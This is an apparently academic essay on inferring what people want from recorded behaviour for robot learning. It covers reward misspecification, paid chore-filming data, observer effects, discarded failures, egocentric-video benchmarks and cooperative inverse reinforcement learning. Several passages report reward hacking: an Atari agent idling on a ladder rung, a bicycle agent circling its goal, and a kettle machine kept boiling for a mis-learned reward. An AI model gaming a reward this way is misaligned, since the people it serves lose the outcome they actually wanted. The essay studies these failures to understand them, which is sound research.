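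Asking people what they are doing doesn't always settle whether a clip shows a step or an end. In *The Emergence of Action*, Wegner, Vallacher and colleagues (1984) gave some people coffee in awkward cups, which made them concentrate on the details of drinking. These people were more likely than those with normal cups to accept a suggestion about what drinking coffee amounted to, such as seeking stimulation or avoiding it. They then turned music up or down to match the suggestion. Vallacher and Wegner proposed in 1987 that people tend to describe an action by its wider purpose, but describe its details when it becomes difficult.

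Interviewing people to label recordings of them can suggest purposes they had not considered. If Alice is struggling with a stiff kettle lid and an interviewer asks what she is doing, she may say that she is opening the kettle. If the interviewer then suggests a larger purpose, she may adopt it and even act on it. Her answer would probably still be better evidence than the clip about whether she wanted tea, but it may describe a purpose she did not have in mind before the question.

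### When the nearest goal is enough

Many robots can help a person without knowing her final goal. If Alice asks for boiling water, a robot can boil it without knowing that she plans to make tea. Christiano calls this narrow value learning. A robot that guessed at her goal might decide she wanted caffeine and bring her a tablet, which would be less useful than the water she asked for. Guesses about distant ends are less reliable because errors compound. An observer that is right 80% of the time at each step up the chain of purposes is right only 51% of the time after three steps.

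Knowing only a person's nearest goal is not enough when the usual plan fails. If the kettle is broken, a robot that knows the person wants tea can heat water in a pan or offer another hot drink, whereas one that knows only about the kettle can do no more than report the fault. Knowing the nearest goal is also not enough when the next step would cause harm. A robot helping Anscombe's man would poison the household if it knew only that he wanted the cistern full.

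Marklund and colleagues study what happens when a machine also decides how often to repeat a step. Their example has three states, which in a kitchen could be waiting, boiling water and serving tea. Suppose waiting is worth 0 to Alice, each step spent boiling water is worth −1, and tea is worth 100. While the machine is waiting, there is a 1% chance at each step that she wants tea. The machine can then boil the water and serve the tea, or keep the water boiling indefinitely. Now suppose it has mistakenly learned a reward of 5 for boiling water.

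| What the machine does | Average per step by Alice's reward | Average per step by the learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Serves tea whenever Alice wants it | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Keeps the water boiling | −1 | 5 |

The machine keeps the water boiling, which is the worst thing it could do by Alice's standards. Its reward for serving a cup of tea is 20 times its reward for keeping the water boiling for one step, but after serving tea it has to wait about 100 steps before it can serve another cup. With these numbers, any reward above about 1 per step for boiling water would have the same effect.

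Marklund and colleagues describe the error as mixing reward with value:

r̂ = (1 − w)r + wV\*

Here r is the true reward, V\* is how good each state is, counting its future, and w is the size of the mistake. In the kettle example, a w of about 0.06 gives boiling water a reward of 5. They prove that however small w is, the machine will do the worst possible thing if the end is valuable enough and the chances to reach it are rare enough. The proof covers only this three-state example, but they expect similar trouble wherever people can't often reach the rewarding states and a machine can easily stay in a state that leads to them but is worth little in itself.

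Short clips make it more likely that a step will be mistaken for the end it serves. When people choose the better of two clips, they may judge both what happens in each clip and where it leaves things. A common method of learning rewards from these choices assumes that people judge only what happens. Marklund and colleagues prove that if each clip shows a single step, and the comparisons are unlimited and cover all the states, this method learns the value of each state instead of its reward. With longer clips, it learns a mixture of the two.

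A 2018 experiment by Borja Ibarz and colleagues shows how a step can be mistaken for the end it serves. Software learned Atari games from rewards based on human judgements. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. The software climbed to the top rung and stayed there, because it kept receiving the learned reward for what was only a sensible step.

One remedy is to reward changes in value instead of value itself, as some progress reward models do. The software would then get no reward for staying on the ladder's rung, nor a robot for keeping a kettle on the boil. However, losses in value must count as well as gains. In a 1998 experiment that Marklund and colleagues cite, software rewarded for steering a bicycle closer to a goal learned to ride in circles around it. Even if losses count, a robot trained on clips that end when the water boils would still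 treat boiling water as the goal, and would put the kettle on for Alice while she was drinking her tea.

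## Behaviour staged for the camera and the discarding of failures

Alice may also be boiling the kettle because a company is paying her to film it. If so, she might pour the water away when the clip ends. Paid footage makes it harder to infer what people want, because people may act differently when they are filmed and the companies that collect the footage keep only some of it.

### Filming chores for money

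Filming ordinary work to train robots became a sizeable business in 2026. Memories.ai, a startup that sells first-person video to robot developers, reports that its network recorded more than 1 million hours in its platform's first month of testing, and it wants more than 10 million by March 2027 (Shao, 2026, *In the Race for Robot Training Data*). Figure, which makes humanoid robots, collects footage through its own app. Its *Introducing Index* reports that people upload 30 minutes of video every second, or about 43,000 hours a day. Yang's *How filming your chores could train the android butlers of the future* describes a smaller supplier, Micro1, which receives over 160,000 hours a month from about 4,000 people. That is roughly 40 hours each, in line with the company's minimum of 10 hours a week.

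The pay varies widely. A woman in Chennai told reporters that she earns 250 rupees, just over $2, for an hour of video of herself doing housework such as slicing mangoes (Dawn, 2026). Yang gives a usual range of $5 to $20 an hour.

Many of the rules are about hands. Reece Rogers, a writer for Wired, spent a week filming chores with a phone strapped to his forehead. One platform he tried, Luel, paid $6.60 for an hour of video and required his hands to be visible 95% of the time. In passages that Longreads quotes, Rogers hunches over a cucumber so that the phone can capture all ten fingers. He also says Luel rejected a five-minute video of him washing up because his hands were missing from too many frames. *The Gig Workers who are Training Humanoid Robots at Home* (Kim, 2026), a story for MIT Technology Review, describes a medical student in Nigeria who keeps his hands in the frame by raising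 them like a sleepwalker and putting a sheet on his bed slowly.

Some of the work is repetitive. In the KAZU interview *He filmed himself doing household tasks — for AI robots*, Rogers recalls tying his shoes about 20 times. NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026) describes a building in southern India where the company Objectways has furnished one floor as a three-bedroom house. A woman films herself chopping onions in its fake kitchen. Elsewhere in the building, men with cameras on their heads use robot-like claws to screw bottle tops on and off about 100 times.

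Collectors then discard a lot of what they receive. The founder of Objectways told Yang that only about half the footage its contractors submit is usable. In *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人*, an article for the Chinese outlet Huxiu, 易 (2026) describes filming about 30 minutes of table-wiping and similar jobs for a platform called Mifeng Pai. The platform approved a little over 20 minutes and paid less than 10 yuan, well under $2. It may cut video if something blocks the lens, a movement doesn't meet its standards or the task is incomplete. Contributors also rent the camera, at a promotional price of 19 yuan a day. The basic rate is 20 yuan per approved hour, so without bonuses the first approved hour each day barely covers the rent. Contributors therefore have a strong reason to film whatever the platform will approve.

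Other footage is much closer to ordinary life. Kava and Sigamany (2026) interviewed a grocer who wore a camera while sorting stock and serving customers, in *Bengaluru market vendors hired to train AI robots that could replace them*. The Free Press describes two cleaners and a chef who wore cameras while working for a customer who got their services free. The customer presumably wanted a clean floor and a proper meal, so the workers had to produce both. One of the factory workers NPR met was packing aprons, which she would have been doing anyway. She learned from the reporters, not her employer, that the footage was for training robots. Her recording is probably a better guide to normal work than one from a fake kitchen, though keeping workers uninformed is a poor way to get such footage.

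### A chore or an accepted upload

A person filming for pay has at least two objectives, finishing the chore and getting the video accepted. We can write the reward for a filmed trajectory ξ as

R_filmed(ξ) = R_home(ξ) + m × A(ξ)

where R_home is what the person would care about without a camera, A is the number of minutes the platform approves, and m is how much the pay for each minute matters to them. An observer who leaves out the second term will attribute its effects to the first.

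Suppose Alice's usual quick way of washing up is worth 6.6 to her and a slow way with her hands in view is worth 6.0. With β at 1, she would choose the slow way about 35% of the time. If payment for approved video adds 2 to the value of the slow way, she would choose it about 80% of the time. An observer who ignores the pay would conclude that she values the slow way 1.4 more than the quick one, when she actually values it 0.6 less.

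Payment by length also encourages slowness. Toloka, a data company, asks for "natural, real-world tasks" on its recruitment page *Get paid to record*, but offers to pay by the amount of video uploaded. At Luel's rate, an accepted video of washing-up earns 55 cents if it lasts five minutes and $1.10 if it lasts ten.

An observer who knows the rules can allow for them. Raised hands are no evidence of how someone likes to make a bed if the platform would have rejected anything else, just as Alice's detour was no evidence about the rug when a stair gate blocked the direct route. But the observer needs the rules along with the footage, and the rules don't explain everything that a camera changes. Rogers told his interviewer that he hurried out of the back door with his rubbish and back again because he was embarrassed, but a viewer might conclude that he was short of time.

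The repeated takes contain better evidence if they are kept together. Someone who wants tied shoes has no reason to untie them straight away and start again. Rogers did this repeatedly, which shows that he wanted something other than tied shoes. If a collector cuts the session into 20 clips, each starting with loose laces and ending with a bow, every clip will look like evidence that he wanted his shoes tied.

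Staged clips can still be good evidence of a person's immediate goal. The men with the claws are trying to put the tops on the bottles, and a robot could learn how to do that from them. The footage can't show when anyone would want a bottle closed, or how much effort they would put into closing it at home. The choice of chores can also be misleading. Micro1 tells its contributors to record anything they think they would want a robot to do for them, so their choices may show which jobs they would like to give up rather than which results they value most.

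### How people behave when someone is watching

Hospitals provide some of the clearest measurements of how being watched changes behaviour. Srigley, Furness and colleagues (2014), in *Quantification of the Hawthorne effect in hand hygiene compliance monitoring using an electronic monitoring system*, studied two hospital units for eight months. An electronic system recorded every use of soap and hand rub and tracked the auditors who visited to check whether staff were cleaning their hands.

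| Dispensers | Uses per dispenser per hour |
|---|---|
| In sight of an auditor | 3.75 |
| Out of sight of the auditors at the same time | 1.48 |
| In the five minutes before an auditor arrived | 1.50 |
| The same dispensers a week earlier | 1.07 |

The second and third rows make it unlikely that the auditors just came at busy times. Dispenser use did not change significantly inside patients' rooms, so the effect seems to have been limited to places where staff could see an auditor. The study covered only one hospital and counted how often staff used dispensers, not how often they cleaned their hands when they should have, but a difference of two and a half times is still large.

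Pictures of eyes have a much weaker effect, if they have one. In 2006, Bateson, Nettle and Roberts reported that people in a university coffee room paid nearly three times as much into an honesty box when a picture above it showed eyes instead of flowers. Northover, Pedersen and colleagues (2017) combined many such experiments in *Artificial surveillance cues do not increase generosity* and found no overall effect. Dear, Dutton and Fox (2019) did find less antisocial behaviour near pictures of eyes in *Do 'watching eyes' influence antisocial behavior?*, so the question is still open. A head-mounted camera is more like an auditor than a picture of eyes, because somebody may check the footage and refuse to pay for it.

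Behaviour in front of an audience can be as sincere as behaviour in private. A nurse who cleans her hands more often near an auditor may believe that she should always clean them that often, and a hospital robot would do better to copy what she does when the auditor is there. But an observer who saw her only at those times would overestimate how much time she spends cleaning her hands on a busy shift.

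The economist Timur Kuran studies a more deliberate change, which he calls preference falsification. People misrepresent what they want because of social pressures they perceive. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), Kuran divides what a person gains from expressing a preference in public into three parts. If x is the preference they hold privately and y is the one they express, the total is

U(y) = I(y) + R(y) + E(x, y)

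I is the value of the outcome, R is the value of other people's reactions, and E is the satisfaction of being honest, which is greatest when y equals x. People falsify their preferences when the gain in R outweighs the losses in I and E.

Suppose Alice normally throws vegetable peelings in the general rubbish but carries them to the compost when she is filming, because she thinks strangers will disapprove. If other people who film their kitchens feel the same pressure, their clips will all be misleading in the same direction, and collecting more of them will only make an observer more confident that people like composting. Kuran describes something similar in Eastern Europe before 1989, where many people who privately opposed communist governments supported them in public and so misled one another about how much support the governments had.

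### When showing reveals more than doing

An audience can also make people easier to understand, because someone who knows that a learner is watching may move in a way that makes the goal obvious. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) calls this showing, as opposed to doing. Its model starts with a Boltzmann-rational person who is only doing a task and takes trajectory ξ with probability P_do(ξ | R). An observer who assumes this uses Bayes' rule to form the belief P_obs(R | ξ), as in ordinary Bayesian IRL.

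A person who is showing thinks about what this observer would conclude, and favours trajectories that lead to the right answer:

P_show(ξ | R) ∝ [P_obs(R | ξ)]ᵅ

The higher α is, the harder the person tries to be clear. The model includes only trajectories that someone doing one of the possible tasks might plausibly take, which rules out bizarre signals.

Suppose the sink and the back door are on the same wall, and a camera records only Alice's first few steps with the pot. Walking straight ahead is worth 6.6 to her whether she is going to the sink or the door. Curving towards her destination is worth 6.0, and curving away from it is worth 5.0. She is going to the sink, but the observer initially considers the two destinations equally likely. With β at 1 and α at 4, the model gives these results.

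| First steps | Probability if she is doing | Observer's belief that she is going to the sink | Probability if she is showing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead | 57% | 50% | 18% |
| Curving towards the sink | 31% | 73% | 81% |
| Curving towards the back door | 12% | 27% | 1% |

The most efficient route gives the observer no information, so Alice usually avoids it when she is showing.

Ho and colleagues tested the idea with people who moved around simple grids on a screen. Some just did the task, while others knew that someone would learn from their moves. The second group more often took routes that signalled the goal, even when a more direct route was available. In one experiment, some tile colours were safe and others lost people points. Those demonstrating for a learner went out of their way to step on safe tiles, which showed that those colours were harmless. An ordinary IRL algorithm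 also learned the rewards better from these routes, even though it was designed for people who were only doing the task.

*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) shows that it is risky for robots to interpret demonstrations as lessons. The paper compares a literal robot, which assumes the person is just doing the task, with a pedagogic robot, which assumes the person is showing it how. It proves that when the person and the robot want the same result, the literal interpretation is more robust to the robot being wrong about which kind of person it is observing.

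The table above helps to explain this. Suppose Alice isn't trying to show anything and happens to curve towards the back door, as she does on 12% of her trips to the sink. A literal observer would be 73% sure that she was going to the door. A pedagogic observer would be 98% sure, because someone showing that she was going to the sink would almost never curve towards the door. The opposite mistake does less damage. If Alice is showing and curves towards the sink, a literal observer would still be 73% sure of the right answer, compared with 98% for a pedagogic observer. Milli and Dragan's experiments with human data also suggested that the pedagogic assumption is fragile.

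Paid filming resembles showing in that slow movements and visible hands make it easier to see how fingers hold an object. But the contributors aren't told which goals a learner might confuse, and the rules only require them to make their hands visible, which doesn't make their reasons clear. A pedagogic robot could infer too much from a movement that someone made only to satisfy the rule about hands. A literal robot would also be wrong about why the person moved that way, but its mistake would be smaller.

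### What disappears with the failures

Discarding failures makes sense if a robot is only going to copy what it sees, because it could otherwise learn to copy the failures. But it causes trouble for an observer who wants to know what people prefer. Suppose Alice turns 200 pancakes on camera, half by tossing them and half with a spatula, and a collector keeps only the recordings of successful turns.

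| | Tossed | Turned with a spatula |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 100 | 100 |
| Successful attempts | 60 | 95 |
| Success rate in the clips | 100% | 100% |
| Share of all attempts | 50% | 50% |
| Share of all clips | 39% | 61% |
| Pancakes lost for each clip | 0.67 | 0.05 |

Both methods now look perfect, and tossing looks less popular than it was. In general, if a person chooses action a with probability π(a) and the collector keeps a proportion p(a) of those attempts, the action's share of the clips is

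π(a) p(a) / Σ π(a′) p(a′)

For a Boltzmann-rational person, π(a) is proportional to exp(βQ(a)), so the share of clips is proportional to

exp(βQ(a)) p(a) = exp(β[Q(a) + ln p(a) / β])

The clips therefore look exactly as if Alice added ln p(a)/β to the value of each action a. With β at 1, this lowers the apparent value of tossing by 0.51 and of using the spatula by 0.05, so tossing seems worth 0.46 less than using the spatula when she values them equally.

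The error about risk is larger. Suppose a good pancake is worth 10 to Alice, a ruined one is worth nothing, and a successful toss gives her an extra f. If she chooses the two methods equally often, they must have the same expected value:

0.6 × (10 + f) = 0.95 × 10

This makes f about 5.8. Alice enjoys tossing so much that she will lose 35 more pancakes in every 100 to do it. An observer with only the clips thinks both methods always work. To explain why she tosses only 39% of the time, the observer infers an f of −0.46, which means she slightly dislikes tossing.

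Keeping the failures in the record still wouldn't determine f, because the mess and annoyance of a ruined pancake may also make Alice worse off by an amount c. The two methods then have the same expected value when 0.6f = 3.5 + 0.35c, so f is 5.8 if c is 0 and 8.75 if c is 5. The complete record is consistent with both possibilities, but it does rule out a dislike of tossing, as long as a ruined pancake is no better for her than nothing.

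The clips also hide effort. Alice needs an average of 1.7 tosses for each success. If she keeps trying until one works, the number of attempts she is willing to make is evidence of how much she wants to toss a pancake, but a clip of the last attempt shows only one. The collector also discards footage of what she does after a failure. She probably doesn't care much about a pancake's shape if she shrugs and eats a torn one, but she probably does if she bins it and starts again.

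Discarding failures can even make it look as though people are avoiding something that they do quite often. In an earlier example, 30% of sensible routes crossed the rug, and ten clips without a crossing made an observer 97% sure that something kept Alice off it. Now suppose the collector rejects any clip with a spill, and a full pot drips in four crossings out of five. If Alice doesn't mind the rug, crossings make up only

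(0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7) ≈ 8%

of the remaining clips. The chance that ten clips show no crossing rises from 3% to 44%, so an observer who knew about the rule should be only 69% sure. An observer who didn't know about it would still be 97% sure.

The same arithmetic applies when a platform rejects clips for other reasons, with p(a) as the chance of approval. A rule that hands must be visible will remove more clips of someone reaching to the back of an oven than of someone chopping onions on a worktop. This could make a collection less varied in ways that buyers don't expect. An unusual method is also more likely to break a rule about standard movements, such as Mifeng Pai's, although Figure presents contributors' idiosyncratic ways of completing tasks as an advantage of its data.

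The shares are easy to correct if the approval rate for each way of doing the task is known. Dividing the 60 tossing clips by 0.6 and the 95 spatula clips by 0.95 gives 100 attempts at each. An overall rate, such as Objectways' one half, isn't enough. Collectors may not know the separate rates, because contributors can delete a bad take before uploading anything. 易 also explains that the hours people record, the hours a platform approves and the hours a customer finally accepts often differ, because customers can send back footage that the platform has approved. The correction also restores only the number of failures, and can't recover what Alice did after them.

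### Learning from attempts that failed

Some developers have started to generate the failures that their data lacks. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, observe that successes dominate robot datasets. Tian and colleagues also blame this shortage of failures for reward models that score bad attempts too highly. Tu and Wang's software takes successful robot demonstrations and alters the actions, such as when the gripper closes or where the arm goes. It then trains a model to generate video of what would happen next. No real footage exists to compare with these predictions, so the software scores them on whether the robot follows the altered actions and whether the result is physically plausible. This could help a robot foresee accidents, but it does not show which accidents people are willing to risk, because the software invented them.

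Real failures contain more evidence about people. Idrees and Choi (2026), in *TRACK-AND-COMPLETE*, trained a simulated humanoid robot on single videos of people failing at tasks such as jumping onto a box or walking along a log. The six videos came from Oops!, a collection of mishap clips. Using frames from each video, GPT-5 inferred what the person was trying to do, proposed three reward functions for completing the task, and estimated when the attempt started to go wrong. Other software reconstructed the person's movements and adapted them to the robot's body.

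The robot's reward at each moment is

r = r_task + λ × r_track

where r_task rewards progress towards the inferred goal and r_track rewards moving as the person did. The weight λ starts at 0.5 and falls to 0 shortly before the point at which the robot stops following the person. After that, the robot has to finish the task by itself.

It succeeded in all or nearly all attempts at kicking a football into a goal, kicking a target and walking along the log. Its success rate was 76% for the box jump, 56% for a handstand and 42% for a backflip. Robots trained with only the goal reward mostly stayed on their feet but never completed any of the six tasks. The part of each video before the failure was therefore valuable, though a collector who kept only successes would have discarded the whole clip.

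Like the toddlers who pulled apart Meltzoff's dumbbell, the system inferred a goal without being shown anyone achieving it. But GPT-5 already contained information about what people who run at a football usually want. Idrees and Choi also chose videos with a useful beginning and a goal that was feasible in the simulation. Six clips are too few to show how often the method would work on other failures.

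Two of the tasks show how hard it is to decide which part of a failure matters. In the handstand video, GPT-5 estimated that the attempt went wrong after about 2.5 to 2.8 seconds. The robot did best when it followed the person until about 6.7 seconds, because by then the person was upside down with their hands on the ground, and the robot only had to hold the position. In the backflip, being upside down counted for only 5% of the reward's weight. When the robot stopped following the person early, it jumped backwards and landed on its feet without turning over.

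## Whether knowledge from outside the recording can fill the gaps

GPT-5 used general knowledge, such as why people run at a football, to work out what people in mishap videos were trying to do. All four views accept that an observer of Alice's clip needs some such knowledge. They disagree about whether the observer can get it reliably from AI models trained on human writing, from the words people use to describe or request a task, or from Alice herself.

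### The case for using AI models

Armstrong and Mindermann identify exactly what behaviour leaves out. If p is a planner, the rule that turns a person's wants into actions, then the probability that someone with reward R has the policy π is

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p)

where the sum covers every planner. Behaviour can't supply P(p), which is how plausible each planner was to begin with. They compare this to David Hume's argument that facts about what is the case can't establish what ought to be without a further assumption.

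An optimist can argue that a large vision-language model contains a rough version of P(p). People constantly write about each other's aims and mistakes, and a model trained on this writing learns which explanations people find believable. It would assign a very low probability to the explanation that Alice wants a dirty rug and always fails to get one. The proof that simplicity can't determine what people want doesn't rule out this approach, because the model doesn't rely on a preference for short programs. And if people share assumptions about one another, as Armstrong and Mindermann conclude, a model can learn them.

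A sceptic can reply that writing is just more human behaviour, so treating "I didn't mean to spill it" as a report of a mistake already assumes something about people. That is true, but nearly everyone makes this assumption, and developers can adopt it openly. The optimist's argument therefore seems to succeed against the perverse explanations in the proof. It does not settle whether the models judge ordinary behaviour well.

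### Tests on first-person video

*EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can tell what someone in a video should do next. It has 1,853 questions about clips from Ego4D, a large collection of everyday first-person footage. In one clip, a hiking partner is stuck in mud, and the camera wearer has to weigh helping against staying safe. The model chooses the best of five actions and the best reason for it. People got both right 92.4% of the time, compared with 53.7% for the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. In a sample of the models' answers, most errors were about norms rather than what the video showed.

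EgoNormia's correct answers are less certain than its human score suggests. *NoRA* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found that people often disagreed with those answers, mainly because the answers neglected safety and coordination. In a clip of someone mowing a lawn, EgoNormia's answer was to rake up the clippings, while NoRA's annotators thought the person should keep mowing. NoRA gives models no list of options. They have to propose actions themselves and support them with visible facts. When three people each named one action for each of 30 clips, their answers scored 0.257 for agreement with the reference answers, while models scored between 0.28 and 0.39 on a larger set. This wasn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that people agree much less about what to do without a list of options.

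*EgoToM* (Li, Veerabadran and colleagues, 2025) asked multiple-choice questions about the camera wearer's goals, beliefs and next actions. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the correct answers using descriptions of what happened later in the video. *Video-Only ToM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on the same questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 86% on goals, close to the human score of 88%, but only 47% on beliefs, where people scored 72%. The gap on beliefs matters in cases like that of the person who didn't know the cafe was closed. The multiple-choice format also made goals look easier to infer than they are. When Gemini had to describe the goal in its own words, only 20% of its answers were both true and informative.

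*Benchmarking Egocentric Multimodal Goal Inference for Assistive Wearable Agents* (Veerabadran, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) introduces WAGIBench, a test for which 348 participants acted out scripts, so the researchers knew each goal in advance. In one script, a person puts an object in the recycling bin and picks up another, wanting to find out whether it can go in too. People chose the right goal 93% of the time, and the best model did so 84% of the time. When models wrote their own answers, even the larger ones produced a relevant goal only 55% of the time.

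*EgoIntent* (Pan, Wong and colleagues, 2026) cut each clip just before its outcome and asked people and models what the person in it was trying to do, why, and what they would do next. People scored 70.7 out of 100 and the best model 53.8 on the same 320 steps. Three of the four models studied closely did better with only the last frame than with the whole clip. Adding 15 seconds of earlier video significantly lowered the scores of three models, though partly because they then received fewer frames of the current step. The results suggest that models often recognise a familiar situation without following what this particular person has been doing.

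Models can also confuse one person with another. *EgoGapBench* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) added a new kind of wrong answer to some of EgoNormia's questions, an action that another person in the scene was doing. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy on these questions fell by nearly half. In the paper's own test, the model has to choose an action for whoever is at the camera's position, such as an umpire standing behind a batter. GPT-5.4 scored 66.1%, compared with 94.5% for a person. Training on existing first-person data made all five open models tested worse at this.

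The most recent scores are much higher. *EgoLink* (Sun, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports on a November 2026 competition with 4,030 questions about emotions, causes and intentions in first-person video. The best system answered 92.6% correctly. Competitors could train on the organisers' labelled examples, and there was no human score for comparison.

| Test | Where the correct answers came from | People | Best model |
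|---|---|---|---|
| EgoNormia, action and reason | AI-written options that people checked | 92.4% | 53.7% |
| EgoToM, goals | GPT-4 Turbo, from descriptions of later events | 88% | 89% |
| EgoToM, beliefs | GPT-4 Turbo, from descriptions of later events | 72% | 47% |
| WAGIBench, multiple choice | The script | 93% | 84% |
| EgoIntent | Annotators who watched the video | 70.7 | 53.8 |
| EgoGapBench | AI-written options that people checked | 94.5% | 66.1% |
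| EgoLink | Software, from the clips | not reported | 92.6% |

Developers have released stronger models since most of these tests, so the gaps have probably narrowed. But even a perfect score would be only limited evidence that a model can tell what people want, because none of the tests based their correct answers on asking the camera wearers what they had wanted. In a sample from the instructions for writing EgoToM's answers, someone sewing picks up scissors and trims the thread, and the answer given is that they believe the thread is too thick for the needle. That is plausible, but they might just be cutting off a frayed end.

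High scores therefore show that a model agrees with onlookers. This supports the optimists, whose argument depends on models having learned how people usually interpret each other. But high scores don't show that a model would be right about someone most onlookers would misread.

### Facts that nobody filmed

Suppose that of every 100 people who carry a full pot round a rug, 85 are worried about drips, 10 are worried about tripping and 5 are keeping a promise. A model with these exact figures would give an 85% chance that Alice was worried about drips. That would be the best possible estimate from the clip, but it would favour the wrong reason, because Alice was keeping a promise she made to her flatmate last week. A better model of people in general would give the same estimate, since her promise isn't in its training data.

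These errors wouldn't be spread evenly, because a model that relies on what is usual will repeatedly be wrong about people with unusual reasons or customs. Rezaei and colleagues note that all their annotators were in the United States and that norms often differ between cultures.

Personal records could help. WAGIBench gives models a calendar, messages, notes and a history of earlier recordings along with each video. In one example, someone has sent a message asking whether Rosie has been fed. Models did better with relevant records and only slightly worse with irrelevant ones. To protect privacy, however, Veerabadran and colleagues used language models to write the messages and calendars, so it isn't clear how well this would work with real ones. A robot with access to Alice's phone could find her promise if she made it by text message, but not if she made it aloud in the kitchen, because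 there would be no record of it.

### What people say and leave unsaid

Narration can state a goal directly, but the narrator often isn't the person in the video. Ego4D's narrations come from people who watched the recordings and wrote down each action. In Li and colleagues' tests, language models given these narrations instead of video scored best on EgoToM's questions about beliefs and actions. But when models had only the final moment, a frame of video helped more than a line of narration. In one clip, the narrator hadn't mentioned that the camera wearer was reaching for scissors, and language models struggled to predict what came next. A narrator of Alice's clip could write that she walks round the rug, but would know no more than any other viewer about why.

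Alice's instructions are better evidence of her goal, but much weaker evidence about everything else. The philosopher Paul Grice observed that people in conversation try to say as much as the listener needs and no more. Alice doesn't mention the rug or say not to drop the pot because she assumes the listener doesn't need to be told.

Alice's silence is therefore hard to interpret. Suppose a robot thinks there is a 50% chance that she minds drips, and consider how often she would mention the rug if she did. If she treats the robot like a friend, she would mention it only 10% of the time, and hearing nothing should lower the robot's estimate only to 47%. If she assumes that robots know nothing about kitchens, she would mention it 60% of the time, and hearing nothing should lower the estimate to 29%. The robot therefore needs to know what Alice thinks it knows, and she may well be wrong about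 what it knows if it usually seems sensible.

### Learning from surprises

A robot that works for Alice can learn what she left unsaid by making mistakes. Kareem Amin, Nan Jiang and Satinder Singh (2017) study this in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In their setup, a person gives a robot a series of tasks. The robot knows each task's reward Rₜ but not the person's standing preferences θ, so it acts on its current guess at them, c. If the result is worse for the person than the best alternative by more than a small amount ε, the person is surprised and demonstrates what they would have done.

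Every surprise rules out part of the remaining possibilities. Let x be the feature totals of what the machine did and y those of the demonstration. The machine chose x because it was at least as good as y under its guess, while the person prefers y:

(c + Rₜ) · (y − x) ≤ 0

(θ + Rₜ) · (y − x) > ε

Subtracting the first line from the second removes the task's reward:

(θ − c) · (y − x) > 0

This means θ lies on one side of a boundary through the machine's guess. The machine discards the other side, guesses again near the middle of what remains, and repeats the process.

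Suppose a robot knows that Alice's penalty for taking a pot across the rug is between 0 and 10, and guesses 5. One evening, crossing would save her 6, so it crosses. Her real penalty is 8, so she is worse off by 2 and shows it the detour. The robot now knows that the penalty is above 6, and its next guess is 8. Each such correction at least halves the range, so the robot can leave her worse off by more than 0.1 at most six times, however many meals it helps with.

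Amin, Jiang and Singh prove a similar limit for d separate preferences. The number of surprises grows no faster than d² log(d/ε), even if an adversary chooses the tasks. The robot may never learn θ exactly, but what it still doesn't know can rarely lead to a serious mistake. This guarantee is more useful than the earlier results about varied environments because it concerns what the robot does for Alice rather than how precisely it knows her reward.

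The guarantee depends on strong assumptions: Alice's standing preferences stay the same, she notices every costly mistake, and her demonstrations are the best behaviour for her. If she shows the detour out of habit when crossing would suit her better, the robot rules out her true preferences and the limit on mistakes no longer holds. The method still faces Armstrong and Mindermann's problem because it assumes that she is rational. It also limits the number of mistakes but not the harm from each one. That may be acceptable if the mistakes are six drips on a rug, but not if one of them is a pot of boiling water spilled over the flatmate.

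### Treating the person as the source

A robot can also try to learn before it makes a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which made the earlier point about wanting coffee, models this as a game with two players. The person and the robot receive the same reward,

R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ)

where aᴴ and aᴿ are their actions. Only the person knows θ. The robot has a prior belief about θ and never observes the reward, so it has a reason to watch, ask and accept correction.

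The paper proves that in the best joint strategy, the robot can choose its action using only the current state and its current belief about θ. This turns a problem with two decision-makers into a standard, though often very large, problem of planning under uncertainty. The paper also proves that the person sometimes does best by acting differently than they would alone.

In its example, a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. The person goes first and can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot can then make 90 of either or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to the person and a staple 0.48. Someone working alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot that treated this as an ordinary demonstration would conclude that paperclips were worth more and make 90 of them, bringing the total value to 47.8. If the person instead makes one of each, a robot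 that understands the choice as a signal makes 50 of each, and the total is 51.

This works only if both players follow matching strategies, and earlier results showed that a robot can go badly wrong when it treats ordinary behaviour as a lesson. The person must also know θ, and the robot's prior must include the true value. If the robot considers only drips and tripping as possible reasons for the detour, it will never infer that the reason was a promise, however many detours it observes.

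Asking Alice has a drawback too, since it interrupts her. After one detour, the robot was 73% sure that she minded about the rug. If it doesn't ask, it should go round, which is worth 6.0. If it asks, it can cross when she doesn't mind, which raises the average to 0.73 × 6.0 + 0.27 × 6.6, or about 6.16. If an interruption subtracts 1, asking isn't worthwhile for a single trip. But if her answer stays true, the gains add up to more than 1 by the seventh trip.

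Current robots ask for help with something narrower. *Reward-DAgger* (Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2026) uses a progress reward model to decide when a robot should hand control to a person. The robot hands over control if its estimated progress drops sharply, as when an object slips, or stops rising, as when a grasp keeps failing. This method detected failures well in simulation and helped robots improve at real tasks such as moving bread from a toaster to a bowl. But a robot carrying a dripping pot smoothly across Alice's rug would appear to be progressing well, so it probably wouldn't ask for help.

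### The open questions about Alice

Each of these sources can settle some of what the clip leaves open, at very different costs.

| Question | Best source | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Did she mean to drain the pasta? | A general AI model | Almost nothing |
| Did she want the counter dry? | A model's guess, then her reaction if it is wrong | A wet counter |
| Why does she go round the rug? | Alice | One interruption |
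| Does her promise apply to the robot? | Alice and her flatmate | Two conversations, and they may disagree |
| Does the cold tap need to run? | Alice, and a look at the pipe | She may not know why she does it |
| How close can the robot bring boiling water to her flatmate? | General safety knowledge, then trials with cold water | Slower work |
| Should it still cook if the guests cancel? | Her messages, or a question | Some privacy, or an interruption |
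| What does she want from the evening? | Alice | The question may influence her answer |

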